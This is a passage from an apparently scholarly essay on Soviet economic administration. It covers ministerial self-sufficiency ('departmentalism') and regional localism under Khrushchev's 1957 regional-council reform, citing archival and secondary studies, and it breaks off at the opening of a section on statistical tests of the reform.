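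The first calculation would have fitted a director with a quarterly plan better than the second, because a tractor that left the factory in April did not count towards his results in March. If deliveries failed between 7 and 72 percent of the time, unreliable supply explains why he worried, but explaining why he built the workshop also requires the reward for meeting his own plan on time. The parts were not bolts, and in-house work did not always cost 14 times as much. If the workshop's parts had cost only half as much again, a loyal director would have built it when deliveries failed about 3 percent of the time, even if lateness cost just a tenth of the tractors' value. The extent to which an in-house workshop reflected departmentalism therefore depends heavily on how inefficient it was, and the few surviving figures come from speakers who had picked striking examples.

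Ministries also built their own power stations. In a speech that *Pravda* printed on 8 May 1957, Khrushchev said that stations of the Ministry of Electric Power Stations had used 463 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour in 1956, while those of all other ministries and departments had used 680. He put the excess at more than 13 million tons of coal a year. Soviet coal output grew by 28 million tons in 1956, so the extra fuel would have equalled nearly half of that growth. His figures imply that the other ministries generated about 60 billion kilowatt-hours, nearly a third of the country's electricity.

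The calculation attributes the whole difference to departmentalism, though. Some of the small stations presumably served mines and building sites that the main network did not reach and that would otherwise have had no electricity. Khrushchev said only that ministries had "in a number of cases" insisted on small stations when this was uneconomic.

### Houses going both ways

In the same speech Khrushchev described ministries shipping prefabricated houses into and out of the same region. A ministry that built metallurgical and chemical plants had sent 20,000 square metres of them from Karelia, near Finland, to the Krasnoyarsk region in Siberia, and the Ministry of Construction had sent many more there from Kirov. Meanwhile two other ministries had shipped about 170,000 square metres of the same kind of housing out of Krasnoyarsk to other parts of the country. He said that uneconomical transport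 of this sort cost the state several hundred million rubles a year.

Each of these ministries was moving its own houses to its own sites, and none needed to be selfish to do so. A swap would have saved the journeys, but somebody had to know it was possible and have the authority to arrange it. According to the CIA's *Developments in the Organization and Planning of Soviet Industry* (1961), neighbouring factories under different ministries often had to go through official channels in Moscow for the simplest transactions. Of all the conduct Khrushchev called departmental, this comes closest to what dividing tasks and information would produce by itself. It wasted a lot of money, but it is poor evidence that the ministries' aims had diverged.

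The other examples from that spring are harder to classify. *Pravda* reported in April 1957 that eight small enterprises, each for a different ministry, were working a single large quarry, and that each ministry wanted to be sure of its own stone. Two ministries ran steamer fleets on the same river, and the fleets sailed empty in opposite directions. The Chelyabinsk region had 182 building organisations from 25 ministries and departments. The quarry looks like a response to unreliable supply, but the empty sailings look like a failure of the two ministries to talk to each other.

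Cliff lists transport, housing and children's nurseries among the units a factory manager controlled. A worker who lived in a factory flat and left a child at the factory nursery depended on the ministry for housing and childcare as well as wages. Managers short of labour had reason to provide these services themselves, since a new flat could attract a welder just as a factory's own foundry could guarantee castings.

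Ministries also duplicated one another's supply offices. Khrushchev's published proposals for the reform, of 30 March 1957, counted 123 supply organisations in Leningrad and 74 in the Kharkov region. The Ministry of Construction alone had 15 in Moscow and 9 in Leningrad. Borders between ministries cannot explain why a single ministry had several offices in one city. Some of what Khrushchev blamed on departmentalism was probably ordinary administrative growth, in which each new task got an office and nobody closed the old ones.

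### Shell parts from eighteen ministries

If ministries made their own parts because they could not count on deliveries, they should have relied more on outside suppliers when somebody powerful made those suppliers deliver. The arms industry is a partial test of this. Harrison and Markevich describe it in *Hierarchies and Markets* as a small hub of specialised plants surrounded by a wide ring of part-time subcontractors. The 1939 plan for shell parts gave work to eighteen civilian ministries, none of which specialised in shells. In 1938 military orders took up just over 16 percent of the output of civilian engineering factories.

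The army had means of enforcement that civilian customers lacked. From February 1930 it posted "military representatives" in the factories that supplied it. These officers answered only to the defence ministry, and Harrison and Simonov report more than 20,000 of them by 1940. They checked materials, methods and costs, and could refuse finished goods. Harrison and Markevich say no other buyer managed to set up such a system. Disputes over military contracts also went to a central arbitrator instead of the local courts.

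So the arms makers used outside suppliers on a large scale while civilian ministries were making their own bolts. This fits the explanation that ministries made their own supplies because outside supply was unreliable, but it is only weak evidence for it. A plan that assigns work to eighteen ministries does not prove that they delivered, and specialised military factories still supplied 78 percent of military items in 1940. The leaders also had another reason to spread the work, since they wanted civilian factories that could switch to arms production in a war.

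The army's dealings with its suppliers also show what officials did when their rewards depended on their own plan. Each year the army received a weapons budget, and the arms factories had a target for the value of their output. Suppose the army has 10 million rubles and expects 1,000 guns at 10,000 rubles each. If the factories persuade it that a gun costs 12,500 rubles, it gets only 800, and the factories meet their target with a fifth less work. Since the army needed the weapons and most came from a handful of factories, it had to accept their terms. Factories could also meet their targets with less work by reporting a higher cost for a slightly changed model, or by using worse materials.

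Harrison and Simonov show why such cheating was hard to stop. Only the workers and managers who made a gun knew whether the steel was up to standard and the parts properly tested. Each factory had its own quality control department, but some officials at every level were willing to help hide defects to protect the output figures. Here the loss came from a conflict of interest over one contract, which a shortage of information made easy to exploit. That conflict could arise even if the factories' staff thought guns were important.

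Stalin could have ended this quarrel by putting the arms industry under the army. Harrison and Markevich suggest that he probably did not want a single military-industrial empire that could challenge him, and that the rivalry between army and industry suited him. If they are right, some of the divisions between Soviet officials existed partly because Stalin benefited from them, and changing incentives lower down would not have removed that motive.

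### Conduct that late deliveries do not explain

A loyal official might request more than he needed or build his own workshop because he could not rely on his suppliers. Unreliable supply less easily explains why he would ignore a customer or damage a river.

In his proposals of March 1957, Khrushchev said that about nine tractors in ten should have wheels and the rest crawler tracks. A wheeled tractor took 2.2 tons less metal than a crawler with the same engine power, cost about 20 percent less to make, and cost almost half as much to maintain per hectare of field work. He said disputes between ministries had delayed the change. Cliff comments that the ministry that made tractors had no reason to care what the Ministry of Agriculture needed.

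The maker was reluctant even though it would have saved metal too. If its plan was set by the value of output, as in the arms industry, a cheaper tractor would have made the plan harder to meet. Converting a factory also interrupts production, and the maker would have borne that disruption while the farms got most of the later savings. These reasons are inferred from the maker's incentives, since Khrushchev did not give the tractor ministry's side.

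Conflict was more open on the Volga. Makeeva (2026), in *Departmentalization as a Factor in the Deterioration of the Environmental Situation*, used regional archives from Samara, Saratov, Volgograd and Tatarstan to study how industry treated the environment from the 1960s to the 1980s. She found that enterprises tried to meet their targets regardless of the environmental damage. Environmental agencies objected and came into conflict with ministries and departments. The enterprises that broke the law defended their departmental interests and often won.

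The government then issued decrees to strengthen environmental protection. Makeeva found that local officials and managers did not fully carry them out, because the enterprises had no interest in doing so and nobody had an effective way to make them. A manager who used labour and steel to clean up his waste would have had less of both for the output his superiors judged him on. By the end of the 1980s the damage had reached crisis level in some regions, and ministry plans did not record the harm to the people who lived there.

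This case helps separate the causes. The agencies told the enterprises what harm they were doing, so ignorance of other people's problems cannot be the main explanation. Supply problems could make a factory's plan harder to meet, but they do not explain why its managers would treat the river as free to pollute. Rewards for the unit's own results explain both the pollution and why it continued after the decrees. A private firm that pays nothing for its pollution has the same reason to pollute, so this mechanism is not specifically Soviet.

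This may not have been a conflict between departmental and national aims. Moscow punished managers for missing output targets but, despite its decrees, rarely stopped them from polluting. A manager could reasonably conclude that the state wanted output more than clean water, and he may have been right. If so, his aims matched those of his superiors, who had issued two instructions but enforced only the one on output. Other apparent disobedience may have the same explanation, because leaders demanded low costs, high quality and full output in one plan and left subordinates to work out which mattered most.

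There is less evidence for private interests. Harrison and Simonov write that firms which barely met their targets could keep spare labour and capacity, which made life easier for workers and managers. That resembles the slack that Crowfoot and Harrison describe. Careers also mattered when the government created new ministries. Harrison and Markevich cite figures of 10 ministers in 1923, 18 in 1936, 43 in 1941 and 59 during 1946. Each ministry needed deputy ministers, heads of *glavki* and their deputies. Stalin remarked in 1939 that the divisions had made it possible to promote many new people.

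Those posts help to explain why the government kept drawing new borders, but not why an official inside one of them built a foundry. Private motives are also the least likely to appear in documents. No manager would have written to his minister that he wanted more workers to make his own year easier. The scarcity of evidence for private interests is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that they were a cause.

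### What the letters were for

The Interior Ministry ran the labour camps and used prisoners for construction and other economic work, so it had production targets to meet and competed for materials. Zaharchenko, in *«Anarchy» Planning or self-regulation of the soviet economy*, studied the ministry's correspondence with Gosplan and other ministries between 1940 and 1950. The officials argued mostly about resources for the government's assignments and about deliveries that other organisations had failed to make on time. Each ministry tried to get better conditions for itself, and the disputes reached the highest party and state leaders.

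Zaharchenko finds that the quarrels were useful because officials who appealed to Moscow told the leaders how orders were being carried out. This helped the leaders recognise and change plans that nobody could fulfil. Some disputes were personal, and others showed that an industry lacked capacity. The quarrels also wasted materials and created a great deal of paperwork to reconcile the departments.

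Divided interests also helped the leaders learn of failures. A manager who feared punishment had reason to hide his failures, but the ministry waiting for his goods had every reason to report them. The leaders would not have needed such complaints if everyone had been loyal, but because officials hid bad news, rivalry between ministries was one of the few ways it reached the top.

These archives are an awkward source because officials who blamed Gosplan for a shortage were writing to obtain materials, and they gained by exaggerating both the shortage and Gosplan's fault. Nobody wrote such letters about deliveries that arrived on time. A historian who reads only the disputes will overestimate how often supply failed and how hostile the ministries were to one another, though not necessarily by much.

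The papers on the arms industry have a different bias. Harrison and Simonov call their chapter a "view from above" that depends disproportionately on the army's efforts to understand and control its suppliers. The factories appear in it mostly as objects of suspicion. The army was a department with its own interests, and it had reason to call a price inflated even when the factory's costs really had risen. But it also kept more than 20,000 people in the factories at considerable expense, which it would hardly have done if it had believed its suppliers' reports.

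Press editors printed serving managers' complaints when the leadership wanted the subject discussed. The 1940 articles on spare parts and maintenance appeared while the party was pressing for savings, and the 1955 complaints while the Central Committee was discussing industry. Cliff then chose among the printed cases to support his view that the Soviet system was doomed, so his collection cannot show how typical they were. It helps that he gives the source of most of them, and that the managers' accounts and the ministry's own report on spare parts agree about in-house supply.

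### A practice or a figure of speech

In 1957 Khrushchev mocked Maximov, the head of a coke works in Zhdanov, for building a wall between his plant and the neighbouring steelworks. According to Time's *Russia*, the wall was made of slag blocks and was about 900 metres long and 2.6 metres high. Khrushchev, who was campaigning to abolish most of the industrial ministries, said Maximov wanted to "defend his sovereignty". Maximov may have had a more ordinary reason, such as preventing theft or controlling traffic.

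Khrushchev had political reasons for that campaign. Gorlov (2022), in *Политические причины принятия решения об экономической реформе 1957 года в СССР*, argues that he needed the support of the regional party secretaries, and that the reform gave them control over the economy as well as politics. Every story about a wasteful ministry helped to justify moving factories from his rivals' supporters in Moscow to officials whose backing he wanted. The stories may still be true, but nobody was looking equally hard for ministries that cooperated.

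Historians have recently returned to the term "departmentalism". The Tyumen historian Igor Stas edited a volume that presents it as central to understanding Soviet history, and as something that shaped towns, daily life and social rank as well as industry. Popov (2025) discusses the volume in *Я ведаю, так что и вам придется*, part of a forum in the journal *Ab Imperio*. He examines how ministries and enterprises acted as separate centres of power and knowledge, with influence over housing, urban services and their employees' sense of belonging. He welcomes the new evidence and the attempt to get beyond labels such as "bureaucracy", but asks whether departmentalism was a distinct way of organising modern life or only a by-product of specialised Soviet political language.

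In the same forum, Khlevniuk agrees that competing administrative bodies, which bargained for power and resources, drove a system that looked like a single hierarchy. Koleva and Kolev, by contrast, claim that departmentalism in northern Tyumen was mainly a "figure of speech". They disagree partly because they ask different questions, and both can be right. Khlevniuk asks whether departments had interests and fought for them, whereas Koleva and Kolev doubt that the accusation of departmentalism described what happened in one group of gas-producing districts.

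The evidence that ministries and factories behaved this way is strong enough. The ministry that reported making its own spare parts was not accusing anyone of departmentalism, and the army was responding to real behaviour when it posted inspectors in factories. The term is much weaker as an explanation. Saying that a ministry built its own foundry because of departmentalism only repeats that it built its own foundry. The term also groups the Stalingrad engineer, who needed parts to finish his tractors, with the Volga managers who went on polluting after the agencies had objected.

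Judging by the cases, unreliable supply was probably the main reason ministries started making their own parts. Glebovsky's account of the practice's wartime origin supports this. Rewards for the unit's own results better explain why ministries kept doing it at such a high cost, and why they overcharged the army and neglected people outside the plan. Houses crossed the country in both directions because information was divided, which also made the other abuses easier to hide. A collection of complaints can't establish how much each cause contributed overall, because nobody recorded the cases where a ministry bought its bolts from a specialised plant and received them on time.

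## Regions keeping resources at home: the record before, during and after the 1957 reform

While ministries ran industry, a regional first secretary could keep far less for his region than a minister could keep for his ministry. The factories in his region got their metal, machines and building money through Moscow, and he had to agree on the choice of their directors with the ministries. He had no right to make a steelworks sell its plate to a local builder, or to spend a smelter's funds on a hospital. But he had influence over the directors, who were party members and needed his goodwill.

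Directors and local party officials often used this closeness to protect each other. Ha (1996) explains in *The CPSU and the Sovnarkhoz Reform* that both had to answer for the plan, so both gained from keeping some capacity and materials in reserve. Under Stalin, Moscow paid little attention to local wishes but overlooked broken rules when a region fulfilled its plan. These hidden reserves are hard to classify as either departmentalism or localism because both the factory and the region benefited.

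First secretaries had more freedom in agriculture, for which they were directly accountable. Khlevniuk (2007), in *Региональная власть в СССР в переходный период*, describes a case in Krasnodar, a southern territory led by V. M. Suslov. Krasnodar had formally accepted higher targets for delivering farm products to the state, and exceeding the plan would have helped Suslov's career. But district leaders pressed members of the regional party bureau to lower the targets, the bureau pressed Suslov, and he gave in. He admitted this in February 1957 at the meeting called to dismiss him, where he had reason to blame the bureau. If his account is roughly right, a region could hold back resources even when delivering them would have served its chief's ambitions.

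Moscow could replace a regional leader more easily than the officials around him. The party replaced 45 of 84 republican and regional first secretaries between March 1953 and February 1956, but Khlevniuk found that most of the new men came from the same job in another region. They usually kept the local officials they inherited, because bringing a large staff from outside breached party etiquette and annoyed the locals, on whom a newcomer depended.

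### Khrushchev's diagnosis

According to the CIA's *Soviet Economic Policy* (1957), by the end of 1956 output of coal, iron, steel, cement and timber was below plan, and low birth rates in the 1940s were limiting the supply of new workers. The government cut its targets for 1957. Khrushchev proposed his reorganisation in February, within days of the legislature's meeting on the reduced plan.

Ha distinguishes two remedies that Soviet leaders had debated since Stalin's death. Georgy Malenkov, who had headed the government until 1955, wanted more investment in consumer goods and more authority for managers and lower state officials. Khrushchev wanted the party to take a larger part in running the economy, through a new set of organisations. He accepted that central ministries had suited the early years, when the country needed more heavy industry of almost any kind. But he argued that by 1957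 the regions had developed economies and enough trained people to manage them. Ha criticises this plan for leaving prices, managers' incentives and enterprises' rights almost untouched.

Khrushchev expected localism. He feared that the regions would replace the ministries' self-sufficiency with their own, and he relied on a more active party to prevent it. But the party official best placed to restrain a region was its first secretary, and Khrushchev was promising to promote first secretaries whose regions did well. CIA analysts also predicted in 1957 that regional "special interests" would in time replace the barriers between ministries.

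Malenkov opposed the plan, along with Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich, two of Stalin's oldest associates. Khrushchev defeated all three in June 1957. Ha thinks the struggle rushed the preparation and left many details for later. The May law was milder than the proposals Khrushchev had published in March. The CIA analysts attributed this to practical difficulties and perhaps to the need for agreement among the leaders.

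### Who got a council, and what it could decide

Khrushchev had given no clear rule for drawing the new borders, and many first secretaries argued for a council of their own even when their region was too small for one to make economic sense. One proposal would have created a single eastern Siberian region with its centre in Irkutsk. Organov, the first secretary of neighbouring Krasnoyarsk, replied that it would be too big to manage and that his own territory was complex enough to stand alone. The two sides also disagreed about whether development should rest on power from both the Angara and the Yenisei rivers or on the Yenisei alone.

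Ha's explanation is that a secretary without a council had no separate results to show Moscow. Some secretaries had less to gain from a council of their own. Those in Novgorod, next to Leningrad, and in Kirovograd, next to Dnepropetrovsk, said they were satisfied to join their larger neighbours, on which their industry already depended. The prospect of being rewarded for their own council's results may therefore have influenced how many councils were created, as well as how the councils behaved afterwards.

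Under the Supreme Soviet of the USSR's *Law on Further Improving the Organization of Management of Industry and Construction* (1957), each council formally answered to the government of its republic, which could revoke its decisions, and the central government could suspend them. Council officials acknowledged that in practice they were subordinate to the regional party. Markevich and Zhuravskaya add that its first secretaries could now appoint factory directors without consulting a ministry.

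The councils began work on 1 July 1957, and the ministries closed one by one over the next twelve weeks. According to the CIA's 1961 study, the share of industrial output made by enterprises under the republics' governments rose from 47 percent in 1955 to 94 percent after the reform. These figures overstate the transfer of power. Councils could approve building projects only below 1 million rubles. Money for coal, oil, metals, power and defence was tied to particular projects, and Moscow still set wages and most prices. By 1959 a council could not move materials between branches of industry within its own region.

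A council therefore had little lawful freedom to favour its region, but it had the factories, warehouses and building crews, and was far from Moscow.

### Castings for the neighbours

Complaints about missed deliveries to other regions appeared within about six months of the reform. In January 1958 *Pravda* published articles on economic ties between regions, and officials at a session of the Russian legislature brought up localism. Many of the regional officials had only just arrived from Moscow, so new rewards or disrupted supply are more likely causes than attachment to the region.

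Some early failures were probably due to disorder. *Khrushchev's Revolution in Industrial Management* (Swearer, 1959) describes thousands of officials hurrying to unfamiliar jobs while the government built new channels of command. A foundry without instructions would fail nearby customers as well as distant ones. But Moscow was more likely to hear about the distant ones, because local customers could complain to the council. The complaints show that deliveries between regions failed, but they are weaker evidence that these deliveries failed more often than those within regions.

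Ha also describes a real dilemma for regional secretaries. A secretary who undersupplied other regions faced the charge of localism, but if he supplied them in full he might miss his own plan. Suppose a foundry has promised 1,000 tons of castings, half to a tractor plant in its own region and half to one elsewhere, and makes only 900. An official with no favourites might send each plant 450 tons, but a chief whom Moscow judges on his region's output sends 500 tons to his own plant and 400 to the other.

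Ha thinks that localism was essentially an attempt to protect a region from outside disturbances. A region that specialised would gain from trade if the others delivered but suffer badly if they did not, so its leaders wanted a bit of everything. The CIA's 1961 study also describes councils using unreliable deliveries to justify stockpiles and uneconomic local production. Ministries had done the same with their bolts and foundries, but the councils covered smaller territories and there were more than a hundred of them.

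### Building money, from decree to decree

Officials in Moscow worried at least as much about construction funds. The official documents on these funds cover two years and also give some evidence of why regional officials diverted them.

In October 1957 the government allowed republics and councils to decide on minor building projects, within narrow spending limits. In December it reserved for itself the power to divide investment in metals, fuel, chemicals, power and defence. A decision of May 1958 separated productive investment, such as factories and mines, from non-productive investment, such as housing, so that planners could see more easily when money meant for one was spent on the other.

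That August *Partiinaya Zhizn*, a party journal for officials, published an article on the misuse of investment funds and on localism by individual heads of councils. A decree in October set rules for how subordinate authorities could spend money and materials on administrative, sports and other public buildings. The CIA analysts inferred that officials had been particularly tempted to spend on such buildings.

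In April 1959 the journal condemned officials of the East Kazakhstan council for moving money from heavy-industry construction to local needs. It also blamed the responsible party authorities. Khrushchev had counted on the party to stop such diversions, but here it had evidently gone along with them.

Alexei Kosygin, who then headed Gosplan, told the Central Committee in June 1959 that administrators were still taking money from priority projects. Gosplan responded with a list of 250 projects from which nobody was to divert anything. In November a party document, which Markevich and Zhuravskaya cite from a published collection, reported that investment not authorised by the centre had doubled since the councils began.

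The doubling is the most striking figure in the record of localism, but it is hard to interpret. Markevich and Zhuravskaya give the ratio without the sums, so the amount of money involved could be large or small. "Unplanned" means whatever the centre had not approved, and Moscow tightened its rules in 1958, so a building that passed as legitimate one year might have counted as a violation the next. But officials who broke the rules had good reason to keep projects out of the statistics, so the true increase may have been larger.

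It is also unclear how far the officials thought they were defying Moscow. According to Ha, the government at first told the councils to attend to housing and cultural building, then withdrew the instruction when it feared for the major projects. The reform also let regions put 30 percent of above-plan results towards housing, which many first secretaries welcomed. A council chief who built flats in 1958 might have been following the instructions of 1957. Flats were also a sensible investment for a region short of welders, because housing could help attract them.

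Offices and stadiums are harder to defend as ways of raising output. They are the best evidence in these documents that officials used the reform for their own comfort or popularity, one of the four possible causes. The decree shows that Moscow thought such building was common enough to regulate. It does not give the number of stadiums, and a stadium could please workers as well as the first secretary.

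### Oil under a border

The clearest case of one region harming another concerns oil. Tataria and Bashkiria, two autonomous republics that ranked as regions within Russia, had oil fields on their common border. In 1960 Tataria refused to cooperate in working them, and Bashkiria's extraction costs rose. Markevich and Zhuravskaya take the case from a document of 22 March 1961 in the same collection.

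Before 1957, both sides of the border were under the Ministry of the Oil Industry. The minister was responsible for total output, so he had reason to place wells and pipes wherever they cost least. After the reform, no one below the government of the Russian republic was responsible for both sides. The engineers on each side were probably much the same people as before. The main change was that any effort Tataria put into the shared fields might now improve another region's results.

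Ha reports that oil so dominated Tataria that its council needed only one administration, for petroleum and gas, and that its first secretary said almost nothing about the reform in 1957. Ha reasons that a region with a simple industrial structure depends little on others, so the reform affected it less. This is plausible for most of Tataria's wells, but it fails at the border, because oil flows underground across administrative boundaries.

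The reason for Tataria's refusal is uncertain. Tataria may have wanted to look better than Bashkiria, since Moscow could easily compare two adjacent oil regions. Or it may have seen no reason to spend its own money and equipment on a neighbour's fields. Rivalry is more likely if Tataria gave up something of its own by refusing, as in the example of the withheld castings.

A single quarrel also can't show how often regions behaved this way. It is still worth taking seriously because the harm was in the direction the theory predicts, and it occurred where the reform had drawn a border through something that worked best as a single unit.

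### What Moscow tried

In April 1958 a new rule gave priority to contracts with other regions. Officials who failed to fulfil them without a valid reason faced disciplinary penalties or a fine of up to three months' pay, and repeated failure could lead to criminal charges. In the foundry example, the other region's plant would now get its 500 tons and the local plant 400. The rule took no account of which plant needed the castings more, so the change was not necessarily better for the country.

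It did not end the problem. In July 1959 the government issued a new supply statute with more detailed contracts and stricter enforcement, partly because local authorities were still neglecting deliveries to other regions. The press was still complaining in the first half of 1960. The phrase "without a valid reason" may have been part of the trouble, because a foundry chief could usually blame a late shipment of metal and would often have been telling the truth.

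From May 1958 the party leadership denounced illegal spending. A national campaign followed, and the authorities opened administrative and criminal cases against officials who broke the plan. Markevich and Zhuravskaya judge these measures largely unsuccessful. The CIA's 1961 study suggests that officials who feared an accusation of localism probably also became less willing to use the initiative that the reform was supposed to encourage. After four years the councils still had no well-defined legal rights, so a chairman could not always tell which initiatives were safe.

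The central supply plan covered about 6,000 commodities in 1958, 12,800 in 1960 and more than 14,000 in 1961. Each addition left the regional councils with fewer goods they could divert. It also gave Moscow back the detailed work that the reform was meant to take away, though republican and regional officials now prepared more of the calculations. Kosygin admitted in 1959 that enterprises were getting their approved plans three or four months late.

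**Coordinating bodies (1960 and 1961).** In the summer of 1960 Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan each set up a republican council above the regional ones to supervise deliveries and settle disputes. Russia's had 10 territorial sections and 17 main administrations for branches of industry, and the latter looked rather like the old ministries. The regional councils now took orders from both the republican council and the republic's government. Half a year later the director of the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Law asked for a clearer division of their duties.

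In May 1961 the government divided most of the country into 17 large economic regions, nearly all with a council to coordinate the work of the smaller regional councils. These coordinating councils could study problems and send recommendations to the planners, but could not give orders. For example, one might have proposed a sensible plan for a shared oil field, but it could not have made Tataria accept it.

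From September 1962, Khrushchev enlarged the regional councils, so that each typically managed several neighbouring regions. This was a more direct remedy, because it put some suppliers and customers under one chief. But as with the earlier mergers of ministries, the chief knew less about each factory, and deliveries across the new borders could still fail.

The effect of the larger councils on deliveries in 1963 and 1964 is hard to judge, because Khrushchev reorganised the party almost at once. In late 1962 he split the regional party organisations in more than half of the regions into one body for industry and another for agriculture, hoping that officials who specialised would work better. Historians generally agree that the split caused a good deal of disorganisation.

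When the ministries returned in September 1965, regional officials lost control of industry, and with it most of their opportunity to divert factory output and building funds. The ministries resumed the habits Khrushchev had attacked, as the pollution of the Volga shows. The government again changed organisational boundaries and incentives together. According to Zaria Vostoka (1965), the party newspaper in Georgia, Kosygin's report to the Central Committee covered planning and stronger economic incentives as well as the management of industry. Changes after 1965 therefore cannot all be credited to the ministries.

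### Why the councils ended

The simplest explanation for the reform's failure is localism. Moscow spent years on rules, prosecutions and new committees, but officials kept favouring their own regions. In 1961 CIA analysts thought the regional councils' self-sufficiency had offset the gain from breaking up the ministries' self-sufficiency, and had interrupted sensible shipments as well as wasteful ones.

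Yet the same analysts thought that the leadership was "reasonably satisfied" that the territorial system was workable. They were outsiders who relied heavily on what Soviet officials published, and they may not have seen the figures on unplanned investment. But Khrushchev's actions fit their view, because when the early measures disappointed him, he enlarged the councils and did not bring the ministries back. Factory managers also generally described the new system as an improvement. Soviet writers credited it with shorter rail hauls and fewer unfinished building projects, although the CIA analysts found little proof that the councils were responsible.

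Localism alone also evidently does not explain why the regional system ended, because Soviet leaders had complained of departmentalism for decades without giving up the ministries.

Politics explains the timing better. The party split of 1962 took away much of the power of the established first secretaries, many of whom sat on the Central Committee and could vote in October 1964. The additional secretaries whom Khrushchev promoted in 1962 had no seats on it. Markevich and Zhuravskaya regard this loss of support as decisive for the success of Brezhnev's coup. Nikiforov (2025), in *Now We'll Live! Brezhnev and Kosygin Are Not Khrushchev*, also finds that having two first secretaries in each region significantly affected politics on the upper Volga. The new leaders reunited the party organisations in November 1964, a decision that Chotiner (1985) examines in *Dismantling an Innovation*.

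The political explanation accounts for Khrushchev's fall better than for the end of the councils. It implies that the first secretaries who had helped to remove him should have defended their control of industry, yet they lost it a year later. Perhaps they had little left to defend, because once a council covered several regions, few secretaries had one of their own, and the council's chief could play them off against one another. If this guess is right, the larger councils, which Khrushchev created to reduce localism, also weakened support for the system. The leaders were already planning to restore the ministries in October 1964, so the decision seems to have come with the change of leader and not from new evidence about deliveries.

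Ko, in *Khrushchev's Perestroika*, a dissertation on the Dnipropetrovsk region of Ukraine, argues that the end of the reform was not inevitable. Ko found in the archives that the council's staff, structure and work kept growing until the government dissolved it, whereas many accounts hold that Moscow was already taking power back by 1960. Ko also argues that strengthening management by region did not have to weaken management by branch, or the reverse, and that officials kept readjusting the balance between the two.

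The second point has good support. CIA analysts noticed in 1961 that each system partly relied on elements of the other, since the ministries had territorial divisions and Gosplan under the councils had branch ones. The growth of the staff is weaker evidence, because a council can hire more people either to make more decisions or to write more reports for Moscow, and the longer central lists of those years would have required many reports. Dnipropetrovsk was also a big industrial region with an unusually good case for its own council. But Ko is probably right that the return of the ministries was not inevitable. If Khrushchev had not split the party, he might have kept his job, and there is little sign that he would have brought them back.

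### Regional leaders after 1965

Regional first secretaries lost control of the factories but became more secure in office. In *Substate Dictatorship* (2020), Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk trace how regional leaders gradually changed the way they ruled from the late 1940s into the 1970s. The "substate dictators" of the Stalin years kept subordinates dependent and afraid. Under Brezhnev, who disliked replacing officials, more regional leaders became "party governors", who stayed in office for long periods and relied more on seniority and settled expectations.

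Khlevniuk's earlier article describes how dictatorial secretaries ruled in the 1950s. They promoted junior men over the heads of others, so that these men had no ally but the secretary, or chose people with compromised pasts. Some used the security police against their own colleagues; the first secretary of Kirov had his staff followed and their telephones tapped. Other secretaries ruled by compromise, and a weak one, like Suslov in Krasnodar, could end up doing what his bureau wanted.

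It is not obvious whether localism was worse under a dictatorial secretary or a settled group of colleagues. A dictatorial secretary could force his region to meet a painful target, but he could also stop word of his violations from reaching Moscow. In Ryazan the first secretary, Larionov, got the security police to find out who was sending anonymous letters to the capital about the region. A settled group had less need for threats. If its members trusted one another, they could protect local interests quietly for years, and the secretary had time to learn which officials in Moscow could find him extra pipe or cement.

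Scholars disagree about whether these local party bodies restrained departmentalism or took part in it. The American political scientist Jerry Hough gave the more favourable account in *The Soviet Prefects* (1969). He compared first secretaries with French prefects, who represent the national government in each department of France. Ministries ran their own lines of command from Moscow, so someone on the spot had to coordinate them. A first secretary could call in the directors of a steelworks and a railway depot, who answered to different ministers, and press them to settle a delay that they might otherwise have referred to Moscow.

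In *The Politics of Economic Stagnation in the Soviet Union* (1993), which covers the two decades before Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms, Peter Rutland was much more sceptical that party intervention made the economy more efficient. Party officials spent much of their effort on urgent problems, such as finding supplies for a factory about to miss its plan, and did not address the causes of the shortages. These supplies often had to be taken from other users.

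Hough and Rutland disagree more about whether first secretaries' interventions helped than about what the secretaries did. If a secretary persuades two local factories to swap surplus metal for surplus bricks, both are better able to meet their plans and nobody elsewhere loses. If he persuades Moscow to send his region metal meant for another, he helps a factory in his region but leaves one elsewhere short. Hough's description of the secretary as a prefect fits the swap well, while Rutland's criticism applies most strongly to the appeal to Moscow. A region's leader had good reason to do both.

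The record from other periods fits this division. During the war, local authorities broke down departmental barriers by pooling the resources of different ministries. Party officials in East Kazakhstan, however, let money for heavy industry go to local needs. A first secretary fairly reliably opposed departmentalism when barriers between ministries divided his own region. He had no similar reason to oppose localism, because it mostly harmed other regions.

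## Statistical tests of the 1957 reform

If first secretaries neglected one another's regions, the harm should have been greatest in regions whose factories relied on deliveries from elsewhere. Markevich and Zhuravskaya tested this with data on first secretaries' careers and industrial growth in Russia's regions from 1951 to 1967. They found that when the councils ran industry, Moscow rewarded secretaries for industrial growth, and regions with only a few industries fell behind the others.

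### Comparing regions with themselves

Economists who compare Soviet ministries with Chinese provinces have to allow for everything else that differed between the two countries. Khrushchev's reform replaced ministries with regional councils within one country, while the same party ruled and the state still owned the factories. Brezhnev then restored the ministries, so each region was run by ministries, then by a council, then by ministries again.

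The reform is hard to test because Moscow changed the whole country at once, so no region kept the old system to serve as a comparison. If industry had slowed everywhere in 1958, the cause might have been the councils or a change in the plan. Markevich and Zhuravskaya therefore test whether the reform affected some regions more than others. Some invented growth rates show how the method works.

| Annual industrial growth (percent) | Ministries, 1951–57 | Councils, 1958–64 | Ministries, 1965–67 |
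|---|---|---|---|
| Region with many industries | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Region with one main industry | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Growth slows in both regions, but the gap between them is a point wider under the councils. A permanent advantage of the first region can't explain the change, because it would be part of the gap in all three periods. A bad year for the whole country can't explain it either, because it would lower growth in both regions. The gap also narrowed after the ministries returned in 1965, whereas it would have stayed wide if the two regions had simply been drifting apart.

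This check is weaker in the study than in the table because Markevich and Zhuravskaya treat all the years under ministries as a single baseline, and only three of those seventeen years came after the reform. Their estimates therefore do not show separately that the gap closed again.

### Careers, growth and the mix of industries

The data contain 1,225 observations, each for one region in one year, and cover 237 first secretaries. Markevich and Zhuravskaya gave each secretary a career score for each year. A promotion, for example to a national ministry or the leadership of another republic, scored +1. A demotion, for example to director of a factory, scored −1, and staying in the post or moving sideways scored 0. They counted retirement as a demotion because the Soviet Union had no compulsory retirement age.

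The 511 region-years of the reform included 27 promotions and 32 demotions of secretaries, and all the study's findings about careers under the councils depend on these 59 moves. In a typical year, a secretary had about a 5 percent chance of promotion and a 6 percent chance of demotion.

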